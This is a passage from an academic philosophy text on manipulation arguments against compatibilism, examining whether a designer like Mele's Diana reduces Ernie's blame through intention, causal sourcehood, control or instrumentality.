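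We can run the same test on Ernie. Suppose Diana plans only the fraud against the neighbour. A week later Ernie also defrauds the neighbour's sister, which Diana didn't foresee. T* implies that he is less to blame for the first fraud but fully to blame for the second. Yet he committed both out of the same greed and with the same skill, and both trace back to the same zygote. Few people inclined to excuse Ernie for the first fraud would think the second was more his own doing. The problem disappears if Diana plans everything Ernie ever does, but a principle about intentions should also give believable results when she plans less.

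Some evidence points the other way. In Kearns's story of the Ernie who discovers Diana's plan and rebels, the plan fails and he no longer seems unfree. This suggests that our reactions to designed people depend partly on whether the designer gets what she wanted, as Waller's view would predict. But the rebel has turned against the plan, while the Ernie who defrauds the sister has only gone further in the direction Diana set. Neither does what she planned, so an explanation based on the exact act she intended treats them alike.

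### A friend's suggestion

T* also covers influences much weaker than Diana's. Carl, who has sworn off snacks, now and then gives in to a resistible urge that a manipulator has produced in him. The manipulator intends him to eat the snack, intervenes to bring this about, and wasn't prompted by Carl, so T* implies that Carl deserves less blame than if the urge had arisen naturally. Some people will accept this if the manipulator uses subliminal messages. But suppose a friend notices that Carl has been cranky and suggests a chocolate bar, and he eats one. The friend also intended him to eat it and intervened by speaking. It seems odd that her suggestion should partly excuse him.

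Waller replies that the reduction can be very small. She imagines a violent man called Kirk, who hates Victor and is seriously considering killing him. A friend who also wants Victor dead suggests that Kirk do it, and he does. Waller thinks Kirk deserves a great deal of blame, and only negligibly less than if he had decided to kill Victor before the friend spoke. This is plausible, since we sometimes count it slightly in a wrongdoer's favour that the crime was somebody else's idea.

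De Marco and Cyr's main objection is that T* implies the same verdict about Carl and Ernie. People who excuse Ernie usually think he is much less responsible than Bernie, and perhaps not responsible at all, whereas Carl is hardly less responsible than anyone else who eats a snack. De Marco and Cyr then suppose that Ernie and Bernie both act partly on a friend's suggestion, which Diana foresaw in Ernie's case. Both men now meet all three conditions. A defender could say that Ernie meets them twice, through the friend and through Diana, but T* doesn't imply that Diana's contribution counts for more.

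Waller answers that the scope of the designer's intention matters. The intention of Kirk's friend covers a single act, whereas the way Diana builds the zygote dictates everything Ernie will do, so she affects his agency far more profoundly. De Marco and Cyr object that if Diana's intention covers all Ernie's acts, it might make him somewhat less responsible for each of them, but that doesn't explain why he is much less responsible for the fraud. They accept that some of his responsibility for the fraud may derive from his responsibility for earlier acts, and that this part would shrink if he were less responsible for those. They also object that Diana's intention needn't be wide. She could care only about the fraud, and Ernie would still seem much less responsible than Carl.

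Waller's answer also combines how much of Ernie's life Diana's work affects with how much she intends it to affect, and these can differ. Her work affects everything Ernie does, because he grows from the zygote she made. But the natural causes that produced Bernie's zygote affected his life just as widely, so the breadth of the effect can't distinguish the two men. The breadth of her intention can, but then how much Ernie is to blame for a fraud would depend partly on whether Diana also planned unrelated parts of his life, such as what he eats for breakfast.

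### What could justify the principle?

T* matches the judgement that Ernie deserves less blame than Bernie, but people who accept parity reject that judgement. Waller replies to Fischer's *Zygote Argument Remixed* that an effective intention like Diana's matters even if an idle one doesn't. To persuade someone who doesn't already agree, she needs a reason that doesn't depend on the judgement about Ernie.

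She looks for one in Coates and Swenson's theory of degrees of responsibility. On their theory, a responsible person deserves less blame the harder it was for him to act on a good reason for doing otherwise. They measure this difficulty by how different the world would have to be for him to act on such a reason. In their example, Marcia and Thomas each promised to meet a friend at the airport and failed to turn up. Marcia was so depressed that she could barely leave her flat, while Thomas wanted to watch his favourite film. Thomas would have gone if the film had been on an hour later. Marcia would have gone only if much more had been different, so she deserves less blame.

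Waller applies this to two shoplifters. Hanna's mother wanted a daughter who stole as often as possible, so she trained her from childhood to shoplift. Anna has never stolen before and gives in to a passing urge. Each steals the same bracelet, and Hanna seems less to blame because it was harder for her to resist. Waller thinks Ernie is in Hanna's position. She says a world in which he refrains from doing A is less like the actual world than one in which an undesigned twin refrains.

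The comparison doesn't work, because Hanna and Anna differ internally. Hanna's strong and frequent urges to steal explain her excuse, whatever her mother intended. A girl who picked up the same urges by copying an aunt who stole would find them just as hard to resist, and would deserve the same leniency. By contrast, Ernie's greed is exactly as strong as Bernie's. If Bernie would have abandoned the fraud on learning that his neighbour's son was a police officer, so would Ernie. The world where Ernie learns this is arguably more remote, because Diana would have had to plan differently too. But that remoteness depends on how much else would have had to change, not on how hard Ernie found it to be honest.

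It is doubtful that Ernie deserves less blame because some of it passes to Diana, and De Marco and Cyr don't think manipulator-focused views need this assumption. Two people who plan a fraud together don't each deserve half the blame that one fraudster acting alone would. De Marco and Cyr's survey also mentions that Mele allows for a version in which Diana is "stark raving mad" and so not responsible for anything. If Ernie still seems less to blame than Bernie in that version, the reason can't be that some of his blame has passed to her.

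Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, thinks part of having a good life is not being subject to other people's wills, as slaves and members of cults are. Other people influence us all the time, and not all of this influence subjects us to their wills. On his view, someone who gets me to do a thing doesn't subject me to her will if I am able to understand what she intends and by what means, and would not reject her intention if I knew about it. The hypnotist I hire to help me stop smoking passes this test, although she doesn't reason with me. Garnett adds that my failure to reject the intention must not itself result from subjection to someone else's will. So Diana couldn't pass the test just by designing an Ernie who would welcome her plan.

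Garnett also provides what T* lacks, a way to say how serious an influence is. People are more subject to a foreign will:

- the more strongly they would reject the intention;
- the more the influence raises the probability of the act;
- the more specific the intention is.

Carl would probably not object to his friend's suggestion, so it doesn't subject him to her will. He would object to the subliminal messages, but they make him only somewhat more likely to eat a snack. Diana intended Ernie's particular act of fraud and made it certain, and he would presumably be appalled to learn this. If the universe were indeterministic, she could make the fraud only very likely, and Ernie would be slightly less subject to her will.

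This is a well-motivated account of something Bernie has and Ernie lacks, but Garnett says that this independence isn't necessary for moral responsibility. He treats it as an ingredient of a good life, and he thinks it helps to defend the hard-line reply about blame. If we are uneasy about Ernie because he lacks a valuable freedom, a compatibilist can agree that he lacks it and still say that he deserves blame for the fraud. According to De Marco and Cyr, Fischer has similarly suggested that our reactions to manipulated people depend on how autonomous those people are, and that responsibility doesn't require autonomy. It seems possible to pity a man whose whole life someone else planned without thinking any better of how he treated his neighbour.

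Garnett's account supports T* only if being subject to someone's will reduces blame even when it leaves a person's abilities unchanged. Buckareff gives a reason to think this about direct manipulation, where another agent's intention determines whether Plum acts. That reason doesn't apply to Diana, who finished her work long before Ernie had any intentions. A defender of T* therefore needs a reason that applies to Diana's creation of the zygote, perhaps that the fraud comes more from her decision than from Ernie's.

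## Can the designer, rather than the agent, be the source of the act?

If the fraud came more from Diana's decision than from Ernie's, Waller's principle would gain some of the support it lacks. But to show this, one has to explain what it means for an act to come more from one decision than from another, without just repeating the feeling that Ernie is innocent. Several philosophers have tried to explain it by asking what would have happened if things had gone a little differently.

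### A manipulator who keeps her victim on course

Gideon Yaffe (2003), whose account De Marco and Cyr discuss, compares two boys. A jailer shuts one in a dark room from early childhood to make him so docile that he will never help overthrow a certain monarch. The other grows up in the same conditions through misfortune and becomes just as docile. Yaffe thinks the jailer limits the first boy's freedom in a way that misfortune doesn't limit the second's.

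Suppose a page from a rebellious pamphlet blows under the door. The unlucky boy might read it and become a rebel. The jailer's boy might start to change too, but the jailer would notice and undo the change. In Yaffe's terms, the jailer tracks how the boy responds to reasons, so "fewer lives are available" to the boy.

Wanting an outcome isn't enough for tracking. Yaffe doesn't think a monarch undermines the boy's freedom if he is determined to prevent the boy's rescue but can't control his own servants. Tracking doesn't require an intention either, since Yaffe suggests that a robotic tutor could do it without any. So Yaffe's account depends on the manipulator's control, whereas Waller's depends on her intention.

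Yaffe's account was meant for ordinary manipulators, who work on their victims for years, and it is hard to extend to Diana. De Marco and Cyr call a manipulator "online" if she monitors her victim, is ready to correct him and would probably succeed. Diana may not be online, since she could die the moment she finishes the zygote, and then nobody would correct Ernie if he strayed. People who excuse Ernie would presumably still excuse him. The presence of an online manipulator is also not enough for an excuse. Frankfurt's Jones has one, and so has fewer lives available to him, but he is to blame for shooting Smith.

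De Marco and Cyr suggest that a designer as powerful as Diana could do her tracking in advance. While planning the zygote, she considers everything that might turn the man away from fraud and chooses a constitution that will lead him to commit it anyway, so her death makes no difference.

But it isn't clear that Diana's tracking in advance leaves Ernie with fewer possible lives than Bernie. Suppose Bernie would have become honest if a teacher had caught him in his first lie. Ernie would have too, if Diana had already finished her work. If she had foreseen the teacher, she would have assembled a different zygote, which would have grown into somebody else, or at least into a man with a different temperament. But the fact that she would have made a different man doesn't seem to limit the lives open to Ernie.

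### Which decision predicts the act better?

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a more exact account in 2017. It uses interventionism, a theory of causation that Judea Pearl developed in computer science and James Woodward in philosophy. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X, while leaving its usual causes and the background alone, would change Y. For example, a falling barometer often precedes a storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't cause one, so the barometer isn't the storm's cause.

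Causes in this sense can be better or worse guides to their effects. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, separate two measures that Deery and Nahmias combine:

- **Reliability** is how well the cause predicts the effect when we vary the cause and keep the background fixed. An expert darts player's decision about where to aim is a reliable cause of where the dart lands, because it would have landed elsewhere if she had aimed elsewhere. A beginner's decision is much less reliable.
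- **Stability** is how well the cause predicts the effect when we vary the background. In an example of Marius Usher's, one man is shot in the heart and another in the leg, with no doctor nearby, and both die. The shot to the heart is the more stable cause of death, because a doctor might have saved the man with the leg wound.

Deery and Nahmias define the causal source of an event as the earlier cause that has the strongest relation to it on these measures. They add that an agent is fully responsible for an act only if its source lies in his own psychology, specifically in the capacities that compatibilists usually consider sufficient for responsibility. They leave open whether an agent who fails this condition has less responsibility or none.

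Their main example of a background change is a text message. Just after Ernie has decided on his crime, his sister writes that she has landed on Mars. He is so proud that he forgets about the crime and walks away. He didn't know the message was coming, so his decision couldn't allow for it. But Diana would have foreseen it and designed him accordingly. Torek's *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism* suggests that she might have designed him to turn off his phone earlier in the day. Diana's decision would therefore have led to the crime in more backgrounds than Ernie's. Nobody like Diana is behind Bernie's decision, so Bernie is the source of his own crime.

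### An example with invented numbers

The following numbers are invented, to show how the measures work. Suppose we compare ten possible backgrounds to the fraud:

- In four of them, nothing important is different. One is the actual background, and in the others it rains, Ernie has a cold, or the neighbour offers him tea.
- In three, his childhood is different. A teacher catches his first lie, his family spends two years abroad, or his grandfather looks after him every summer.
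- In three, something interrupts him just after he has decided. His sister sends her message from Mars, the neighbour's son arrives in his police uniform, or an ambulance takes the neighbour to hospital.

To measure a decision's stability, we set it to "commit the fraud" in each of the ten backgrounds and count how often the fraud follows. Ernie's decision leads to the fraud in the first seven backgrounds but not in the last three. A different childhood might have led him to decide otherwise, but that doesn't matter because we are setting the decision ourselves. Diana would have foreseen all ten backgrounds and designed the zygote to suit each one, so her decision leads to the fraud in all of them.

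To measure reliability, we hold the actual background fixed and vary the decision among four options: to defraud the neighbour, ask her for a loan, offer to do paid repairs, or leave her alone. Ernie would do whichever of these he decided on. He would also do whichever Diana decided on, because she would have built him to do it. So Ernie and Diana both score four out of four.

Bernie's own scores match Ernie's. The formation of Bernie's zygote is perhaps his closest rival as a source of the fraud. That zygote leads to the fraud in only four backgrounds, because either a different childhood or an interruption would prevent it. Other zygotes would have become other men, but nobody matched those zygotes to the four options.

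Finally, suppose a designer with poor foresight correctly guesses that this zygote will grow into a man who commits the fraud. She would have built the same zygote in all ten backgrounds, so her decision leads to the fraud in only four of them. If she had wanted one of the other three acts, her guess would have been wrong.

| Case | Whose decision | Reliability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie, made by Diana | Diana's | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 |
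| Ernie, made by Diana | Ernie's | 4 of 4 | 7 of 10 |
| Bernie | Bernie's | 4 of 4 | 7 of 10 |
| Ernie, made by a designer with poor foresight | The designer's | 1 of 4 | 4 of 10 |
| Ernie, made by a designer with poor foresight | Ernie's | 4 of 4 | 7 of 10 |

Diana is a more stable cause of the fraud than Ernie and an equally reliable one. As written, Deery and Nahmias's definition requires a stronger cause to do better on both measures, so it wouldn't rank Diana above Ernie. Tierney and Glick reword it to allow for ties, and Diana then counts as the source of Ernie's fraud. Bernie is still the source of his own fraud, and Ernie is the source of his if his designer had poor foresight. Tierney and Glick report that Deery and Nahmias accept a result like the one about poor foresight. If Diana couldn't ensure the crime, they would take the hard line and say that the man she made can be responsible.

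This account handles weak influences better than Waller's principle does. When a friend suggests a chocolate bar to Carl, she can't anticipate everything that might put him off, so his decision to eat it remains the source of the act. De Marco and Cyr agree that an account like this can plausibly distinguish Carl from Ernie.

However, Ernie's own scores are the same in every row. He has the same control over his actions whether Diana or the poor guesser made him, and the same control as Bernie. The account excuses him only because someone else scores higher. It also makes his blame depend heavily on small differences in that person's skill. Ernie would be responsible if his designer scored six out of ten for stability, but at least partly excused if the designer scored eight, even though he and his life would be the same in both cases.

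### Does Diana really score ten?

Usher also has an interventionist account, in which an agent's responsibility depends on how stably his beliefs and intentions are related to the outcome. But he thinks Ernie is responsible. Diana acts thirty years before the crime, so if the background later changed, say because it rained on the day, she could do nothing to ensure that the crime still happened.

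Tierney and Glick reply that this is the wrong way to test stability. We should instead consider a whole world in which it rains on the day, and ask whether Diana's decision leads to the crime there. It would, because she would carry out her plan slightly differently so that the rain didn't deter Ernie. They conclude that Usher should accept that Diana at least mitigates Ernie's responsibility.

The disagreement changes the numbers in the example. If the changes begin after Diana has finished, with nothing earlier to warn her, her decision leads to the fraud in only the four unimportant backgrounds, and Ernie is the source. If each change has a history that she could have worked out in advance, she scores ten. Tierney and Glick's reading fits a deterministic universe better, because rain there must have earlier causes. But when we set somebody's decision by hand, we ignore its earlier causes,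 and it isn't obvious why we shouldn't do the same with the rain. Ernie's guilt doesn't seem like something that should depend on whether we do.

De Marco and Cyr point out that Usher's view can't excuse Ernie if Diana has died or stopped watching, because it explains an agent's reduced responsibility by the presence of an online manipulator. Like other manipulator-focused views, it can't excuse Natalie either, so it has their usual drawback without their main benefit.

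### The boss and the assassin

Tierney and Glick's main objection is that reliability and stability can favour different people. A mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy, and the assassin decides to poison the man's dinner on a Thursday. Her decision is the more reliable cause, because the killing would have changed if she had chosen another day or method, while the boss decided only whether to hire someone and whom. But the boss's decision is more stable. Rain or a cold might deter someone who killed for fun, but the assassin is following orders, and if she fails the boss can hire someone else.

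On Deery and Nahmias's definition, then, neither decision is stronger overall. Tierney and Glick consider several ways to deal with this:

- **Neither is the source.** Then neither the boss nor the assassin is responsible, which is absurd.
- **Being strongest on either measure is enough.** Then both are sources, which seems right. But Ernie is as reliable as Diana, so he is a source of his fraud too, and he no longer differs from Bernie.
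- **Reliability decides.** Then only the assassin is to blame, simply because she had more options.
- **Stability decides.** Then only the boss is to blame. This also gives the wrong result for a distracted driver who hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole might predict the crash in more backgrounds than his distraction does, but he is still to blame.
- **Being a source comes in degrees.** Then the boss and the assassin can both be responsible, perhaps to different degrees. But Ernie's decision is a source to exactly the same degree as Bernie's. Diana is a source to a higher degree, but that takes nothing away from Ernie.

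If the degrees had to add up to one, Diana's share would reduce Ernie's. Tierney and Glick object to this requirement because partners in a crime don't divide a fixed amount of blame between them. The requirement would also mean that any extra cause, however slight, reduced the agent's share. The account would then excuse Ernie because Diana contributed something, and it would no longer matter that she contributed more than he did.

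They also consider counting the boss's order as part of the assassin's own psychology, since it gives her a reason to kill. Her decision would then be as stable as the boss's and also more reliable, so the boss would not be responsible. We could draw the causal model differently to get the answer we want, but if we need a view about who is responsible to draw the model, we can't use the model to work out who is responsible.

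Someone who only wants to excuse Ernie could propose a narrower rule, that an agent loses responsibility when another person's decision is at least as reliable as his own and more stable. Diana's decision meets this condition and the boss's doesn't. But suppose the boss is more thorough. He chooses the poison, the dinner and the day, would have changed any of them if he had wanted to, and has three replacements waiting in case the assassin backs out. His decision now meets the condition too, but few people would excuse the assassin.

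A defender could reasonably add that the assassin knows what the boss wants and has agreed to do it, while Ernie has never heard of Diana. But then Ernie's excuse would depend on his not knowing about the plan or not agreeing to it, and not only on how well Diana's decision predicts the fraud.

Tierney and Glick conclude that causal models of this kind help us find good ways to change an outcome. Filling in the pothole might be the best way to prevent the next crash, but that doesn't make the distracted driver less to blame for this one. Similarly, the best way to prevent Ernie's fraud might be to start with Diana, because she would find a way round most other obstacles, but it doesn't follow that Ernie deserves less blame.

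### Lucky manipulators

De Marco and Cyr test the account with manipulators who succeed by luck. The surgeon who turned the gentle Sally into a killer had first tried the operation twenty years earlier, on an equally gentle woman called Nelida. It worked, and she killed her neighbour Juan. Most of his next patients died, and the others developed strange obsessions, such as petting penguins, so his success with Nelida was pure luck.

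Anyone who excuses Sally will probably excuse Nelida. But the surgeon would have failed if his intention or the conditions had been slightly different. Nelida deliberated properly and is a good shot, so the killing depends far more reliably on her decision than on his. Deery and Nahmias's account therefore makes her the source and gives her no excuse. Waller's principle does better here, at least if it doesn't require skill for an intention to be effective, because the surgeon intended the killing and brought it about.

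The next two cases involve the same accident. A man called Mac is driving with a machine that can change people's values by radio, and he has already programmed the signal. He drives over a rumble strip, and his coffee cup falls on the button that sends it. The machine happens to be pointing at Claudia, a kind woman asleep on a passing bus. She wakes up with murderous values and kills her neighbour Pablo.

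1. In Random Machine Induction, Mac was on his way to a different victim.
2. In Lucky Machine Induction, Mac was on his way to do exactly this to Claudia. His phone tells him that the machine has fired, so he sits back and waits.

In the random case, almost any small change on the road would have saved Claudia, so her own decision is the source of the killing. In the lucky case, a small change would only have delayed her transformation until Mac reached her house, so his decision is a very stable cause and arguably the source. Claudia is therefore responsible in the random case but has an excuse in the lucky case, although the same signal reached her by the same accident in both. De Marco and Cyr find this strange, and think Yaffe's account probably has the same result.

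Suppose instead that Mac was on his way to Claudia, but another driver, Tom, hit the rumble strip with an identical machine. Mac arrives, sees that he has nothing left to do, and leaves her alone. He now resembles Frankfurt's Black, and on Deery and Nahmias's account someone who decides to do nothing isn't a source. Tom isn't one either, because his part was an accident. So Claudia would be responsible because Tom, rather than Mac, hit the rumble strip, which is hard to believe.

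As with Waller's principle, a defender could excuse Nelida and Claudia because somebody bypassed their capacities, and apply the account of sources only to designed agents. But we can retell the accident with a zygote. Suppose Diana accidentally knocks some atoms together with her elbow, and they form Ernie's zygote. On that account, Ernie would have an excuse if she had been planning to build the same zygote tomorrow, because her decision would be stable, but not if she had no such plan. It is hard to see why a plan she never had to carry out should matter so much to what he deserves.

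### Does the designer need perfect foresight?

Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* (2023), argue that compatibilists shouldn't worry about a Diana who assembles a zygote, merely hopes for a crime thirty years later, and gets lucky. She is just one of many past causes of the crime, like the events behind an ordinary conception. They doubt that most people would think that the man she created is unfree. Incompatibilists therefore need a Diana who can predict with certainty what he will do, and Deery and Nahmias argue that no such designer could exist in our universe, even if it is deterministic.

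Their reason is that nothing travels faster than light. Suppose you set up 5,000 dominoes that will take 500 seconds to fall, and the last one switches on a "Happy New Year" sign. As you push the first one, a flare leaves the Sun. Its radiation reaches the Earth about 500 seconds later and disables the switch. You couldn't have allowed for the flare, however much you knew, because no information about it could have reached you by the time you pushed the first domino.

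Diana has the same problem on a larger scale. To be certain of a crime thirty years away, she would need to know about everything within thirty light years that might affect it. If a civilisation thirty light years away sends a signal as she makes the zygote, it could arrive on the day of the crime, and Ernie might stay at home to watch the news instead. She can't know about the signal when she makes her plan. Deery and Nahmias add that small differences can have large effects on brains and societies, so her predictions would become less accurate the further ahead she looked.

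An incompatibilist could put Diana outside the physical universe, where she might know everything at once. Deery and Nahmias reply that he must then explain how she acts on physical things. If he says she created the universe, the story is about a god who planned history, and it may not show how determinism alone affects us. He could also say the story needn't be physically possible, because it is only a way to bring out what determinism implies. They answer that a story with the wrong physics may mislead us about determinism, and they agree with McKenna that our intuitions about such unfamiliar cases are unreliable.

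This reply works better as an objection to the zygote argument than as a way to distinguish Ernie from Bernie. A philosopher asking whether a designer's intention can matter can stipulate that Diana has the foresight, as Mele does. De Marco and Cyr also think that perfect prediction is too high a standard. People form long-term plans for others and carry them out without certainty, and one person can control another without predicting everything he does.

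Deery and Nahmias's definition of a source doesn't require perfection either. In the invented example, a Diana who missed one background in ten would still be a more stable cause of the fraud than Ernie. They can reasonably say that no physical designer would be nearly that reliable, because thirty years of unforeseen events would make her decision a worse guide to the fraud than Ernie's decision just before he acts. If so, a man whose designer made him and then left him alone would normally be the source of his own acts in our universe, and as responsible as Bernie. Their account started as a way to excuse Ernie, but for any designer who could really exist, it would mostly reach the same conclusion as McKenna's.

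A designer who stayed to watch and correct Ernie could do better. Deery and Nahmias accept that the speed of light doesn't rule this out, but say such a designer would ensure particular outcomes whatever else happened, which determinism alone doesn't do.

### Control that doesn't depend on Ernie

Torek objects to the idea that an act has only one source, because the strongest cause needn't be the only one. He suggests instead that Ernie differs from Bernie because Diana's control over the crime doesn't depend on how Ernie deliberates. If one set of motives hadn't worked, she would have given him another. Torek says she "usurps" the control Ernie seems to have.

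Torek argues that determinism doesn't usurp Bernie's control in the same way, because the exact past that leads to the fraud isn't there regardless of what Bernie does. In the best-known physical theories, the laws work in both directions, so a complete description of the universe now fixes its past as well as its future. These laws imply that if Bernie had decided to leave his neighbour alone, the past would have been different in its microscopic details.

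Torek compares this with a link to the future. Alice leaves for work at eight, and two weeks later a particular snowflake blows off an Antarctic ice shelf. If she had left a second later, a different snowflake would have blown away. The laws connect the two events in both directions, but nobody thinks the snowflake takes away her control over when she leaves. Torek thinks the exact past threatens Bernie's control no more than the snowflake threatens Alice's. But Diana threatens Ernie's control if she stands outside the physical laws, because then nothing he does can make any difference to her.

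This difference between the two men is real and doesn't depend on scores for reliability and stability. But Torek says only that it makes an intuitive difference to Ernie's freedom and "perhaps also" to his responsibility, and the caution seems right. Black's control in Frankfurt's example doesn't depend on how Jones deliberates either, and Jones is still to blame. Torek could answer that Diana, unlike Black, caused the act. But she caused it by making a man whose deliberation led to it, and if she had used other motives, they would have belonged to someone who thought differently from Ernie.

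Torek also considers a physical Diana subject to the same two-way laws. He argues that she would either lack enough agency to manipulate Ernie or be so closely connected to him that the two were one agent. In either case, she would not be the designer in Mele's story.

### Whose intention guides the act?

Buckareff also moves the source of the act outside the agent when he argues that, in Pereboom's button case, Plum's decision to kill White isn't Plum's own intentional action. He starts from a common theory, on which something we do is an intentional action if our own reasons and intentions cause it in the right way, rather than from a comparison of how well two decisions predict the act. Donald Davidson's climber shows why the cause has to work in the right way. The climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his grip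 loosens. His desire caused the movement, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. The philosopher John Bishop calls a causal chain "heteromesial" if it runs from one person's intention to his behaviour through someone else's intentional action. Some of these chains also prevent the behaviour from being his own action, as in Peacocke's example of the neurophysiologist who decides which impulses to send to a man's muscles.

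Buckareff thinks that an exercise of intentional agency has to meet two conditions:

1. It begins with an intention that the agent forms himself, in response to reasons.
2. The agent himself guides the process from that intention to its completion.

Plum meets the first condition in the button case, because he intends to make up his mind about White. Buckareff thinks he fails the second, because the neuroscientists make sure he weighs his reasons as they want. They add their own causal powers to the process, which changes what kind of process it is, much as an antidote turns a poisoning into a failed poisoning. Plum would still fail the second condition if they only made the murder likely, so the problem isn't determinism.

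Buckareff argues that an agent's action can come about through someone else's intention even when the two intentions don't match. In his example, Maria intends to give money to Oxfam, and a neuroscientist who wants her to support some famine charity or other intervenes to ensure that she does. The example is meant to answer the objection that Plum and the neuroscientists have different intentions, since he only intends to decide and they intend a particular decision. Buckareff also allows that outside help can leave agency intact. A device in a damaged brain that lets its owner make up his own mind is part of how he acts, because it has no goal of its own and isn't there to serve someone else's.

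Pereboom would point again to ordinary influences that leave our agency intact, such as news that the home team has lost. Buckareff answers that such news doesn't come from anybody who intends a particular decision and knows how to produce it. This is true but may not be enough. In Pereboom's milder version, the neuroscientists press a button once and Plum does the rest of the thinking. They ensure the result, but it is less clear that they guide him while he thinks. If ensuring a result were the same as guiding the agent to it, Diana would be guiding Ernie too, and it would follow that he didn't defraud his neighbour intentionally. That is very hard to believe, because he chose his moment and invented a story to tell the neighbour.

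Buckareff leaves original design aside because he thinks it is quite different from the button case and is unsure how to respond to it. He has some sympathy with philosophers who excuse designed agents, but he also finds McKenna's hard line attractive. His own two conditions seem to favour McKenna. Ernie forms the intention to defraud his neighbour in response to his own reasons, and no one else takes part between that intention and the money reaching his account, so he meets both conditions, as Bernie does.

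## Is an agent less responsible for being someone's instrument?

Ernie decides on the fraud for his own reasons, but his decision also carries out Diana's plan, which he knows nothing about. Marcela Herdova thinks this explains why we judge that he isn't free. In *The importance of being Ernie* (2021), she argues that his acts are only an extension of Diana's and that he is like a tool Diana uses solely for her own purposes. Nobody uses Bernie this way, so a compatibilist who agrees with Herdova can excuse Ernie and still blame Bernie.

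### What makes someone a tool?

Herdova lists six typical marks of being someone's tool, which De Marco and Cyr reproduce, and allows that there may be others. She doesn't claim that any one mark is necessary or sufficient. On her view, a person who has enough of them is to some extent someone's tool, and this removes or significantly reduces his responsibility.

The table paraphrases the marks and applies them to the fraud against the neighbour, which Diana planned, and to the later fraud against the neighbour's sister, which she didn't foresee.

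| Mark of a tool | Fraud against the neighbour | Fraud against the sister |
|---|---|---|
| The user intentionally ensures that he acts in a certain way, secretly, without his consent, and not just by standing back | Yes | No |
| The user has an interest in his acting that way | Yes, because it brings about her event | No |
| Without the user's intentional work, he wouldn't have acted that way or had his psychology, and might not have existed | Yes | Partly: she made him greedy, but didn't intend this fraud |
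| If the user had wanted something else from him, he would have done it | Yes, if the man she built instead would still be Ernie | Perhaps, on the same condition |
| The user goes round his reasoning, leaves it only one option to recommend, or gives him exactly the reasoning that suits her ends | Yes, in the last way | No, because this fraud served none of her ends |
| He has no comparable influence over the user | Yes | Yes |

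Bernie has none of these marks, because he has no user.

On this account, the mafia boss's assassin is much less of a tool than Ernie, because the boss's plan is neither secret from her nor against her will. The account also fits Kearns's stories in which Ernie finds out about Diana. If he carries out Diana's plan from gratitude, the plan is no longer secret or against his will. If he rebels, Diana hasn't ensured what he does.

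The unplanned fraud is harder to explain. De Marco and Cyr use the Sally who kills Henry because he saw her with George's body to raise the problem. They think she has at most two marks in relation to Henry's death: the psychologists could have got her to do something else, and she has no influence over them. But Frankfurt's Jones has both marks in relation to Black, who never intervenes. If two marks are enough to reduce Sally's blame for killing Henry, they also reduce Jones's blame for shooting Smith. If they aren't, Sally is as much to blame for Henry's death as any other murderer. Ernie's second fraud is a slightly better case for Herdova, since he owes his greed to Diana, but most of the marks are still missing.

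Herdova could reply that the person is the tool, not the act. A chisel is still the carpenter's tool when it slips and scratches the table. But she would then have to explain why serving Diana's purposes on one occasion excuses what Ernie does on another, when he is serving only his own.

De Marco and Cyr also object that Carl, whose manipulator gives him urges to eat snacks, has every mark except the third, which would make him more of a tool than some versions of Sally. This objection seems unfair to Herdova, because Carl resists nearly all of these urges. The manipulator therefore hardly ensures that he eats, and couldn't count on him to do something else either. So Carl has about three marks and Ernie has six, which is roughly the contrast Herdova needs.

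A more serious difficulty is that most of the marks describe Diana's secrecy, interests and power rather than anything about Ernie. Only the mark about reasoning has much to do with how he thinks, and it combines three different situations. In the first, the psychologists bypassed Sally's reasoning. In the second, a robber with a gun leaves a shopkeeper only one sensible option. Either situation can excuse a person even if nobody is using her, since a storm could have changed Sally and a fire could make the shopkeeper abandon the till. In the third, Diana gave Ernie reasoning that works properly, and Bernie reasons in exactly the same way.

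Most people used as instruments are innocent for a reason like Sally's or the shopkeeper's. Suppose a poisoner swaps the label on a bottle, and a nurse injects a patient with the poison, thinking it is a painkiller. She is the poisoner's instrument, but she isn't to blame, because she didn't know what she was doing. She would be just as innocent if the factory had mislabelled the bottle by mistake. If she had known it was poison and injected it anyway because she disliked the patient, she would be guilty, even if the poisoner had been counting on her dislike. Ernie lacks the nurse's excuse, because he knows he is defrauding his neighbour and is ignorant only of Diana's role.

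### Puppets and complete control

De Marco and Cyr quote Jenann Ismael, who calls the manipulated agent "merely a puppet, an extension, or an automaton" carrying out the manipulator's will. Lycan's remark about puppets is similar. The comparison fits the case in which a machine jerks Plum's arm. It fits Ernie less well because, unlike a puppet, he considers whether to commit the fraud, and he would still commit it if Diana had died the day after she made him.

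According to De Marco and Cyr, Samantha Seybold holds that a person is responsible only if nobody has complete control over everything he does. This condition doesn't depend on the controller's purposes, so it could excuse Ernie for the fraud against the sister, provided Diana controlled that as well. But if Diana controlled everything Ernie does except which shirt he wears on Sundays, he would lose this excuse for the fraud, which can't be right if he had it before.

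It also matters whether the controller has to use her control or only have it. If having it is enough, Jones is excused for shooting Smith when Black could direct everything he does, even if Black never does anything. If she has to use it, and the condition covers only the act in question, we still have to explain why Diana's control excuses a man who can reason as well as Bernie.

### A zygote made to fit its life

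Schlosser tries to explain how Diana controls Ernie. He first imagines a Diana who watches Ernie for thirty years and keeps changing his circumstances so that he develops as she wants. Her guidance is easy to see. Mele's Diana gets the same result without touching his circumstances, because she has built a zygote that suits every situation he will meet. Schlosser calls this indirect manipulation. He thinks people overlook it because they consider the making of the zygote and the life that follows separately, and neither looks suspicious alone. On his view, the manipulation lies in how Diana has fitted them together.

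To argue that the fit matters, he introduces Eduard, who developed normally in Diana's universe. She knows that in certain circumstances he will make a promise and break it, so she arranges those circumstances. Schlosser grants that Eduard is as responsible as he would be if the same circumstances had come about by chance. But he distinguishes three kinds of circumstances:

- Eliciting circumstances only bring out a character that someone already has. Eduard's are probably of this kind.
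- Formative circumstances, which are common in childhood, shape people in ways for which they clearly aren't responsible.
- Transformative circumstances change people in ways for which they are at least partly responsible.

Schlosser thinks it wouldn't matter if Diana arranged all the eliciting circumstances in Eduard's life, and perhaps some of the others. But if she arranged all of them so that he would perform certain acts, it seems clear to Schlosser that Eduard wouldn't be responsible. Schlosser says the same about Ernie.

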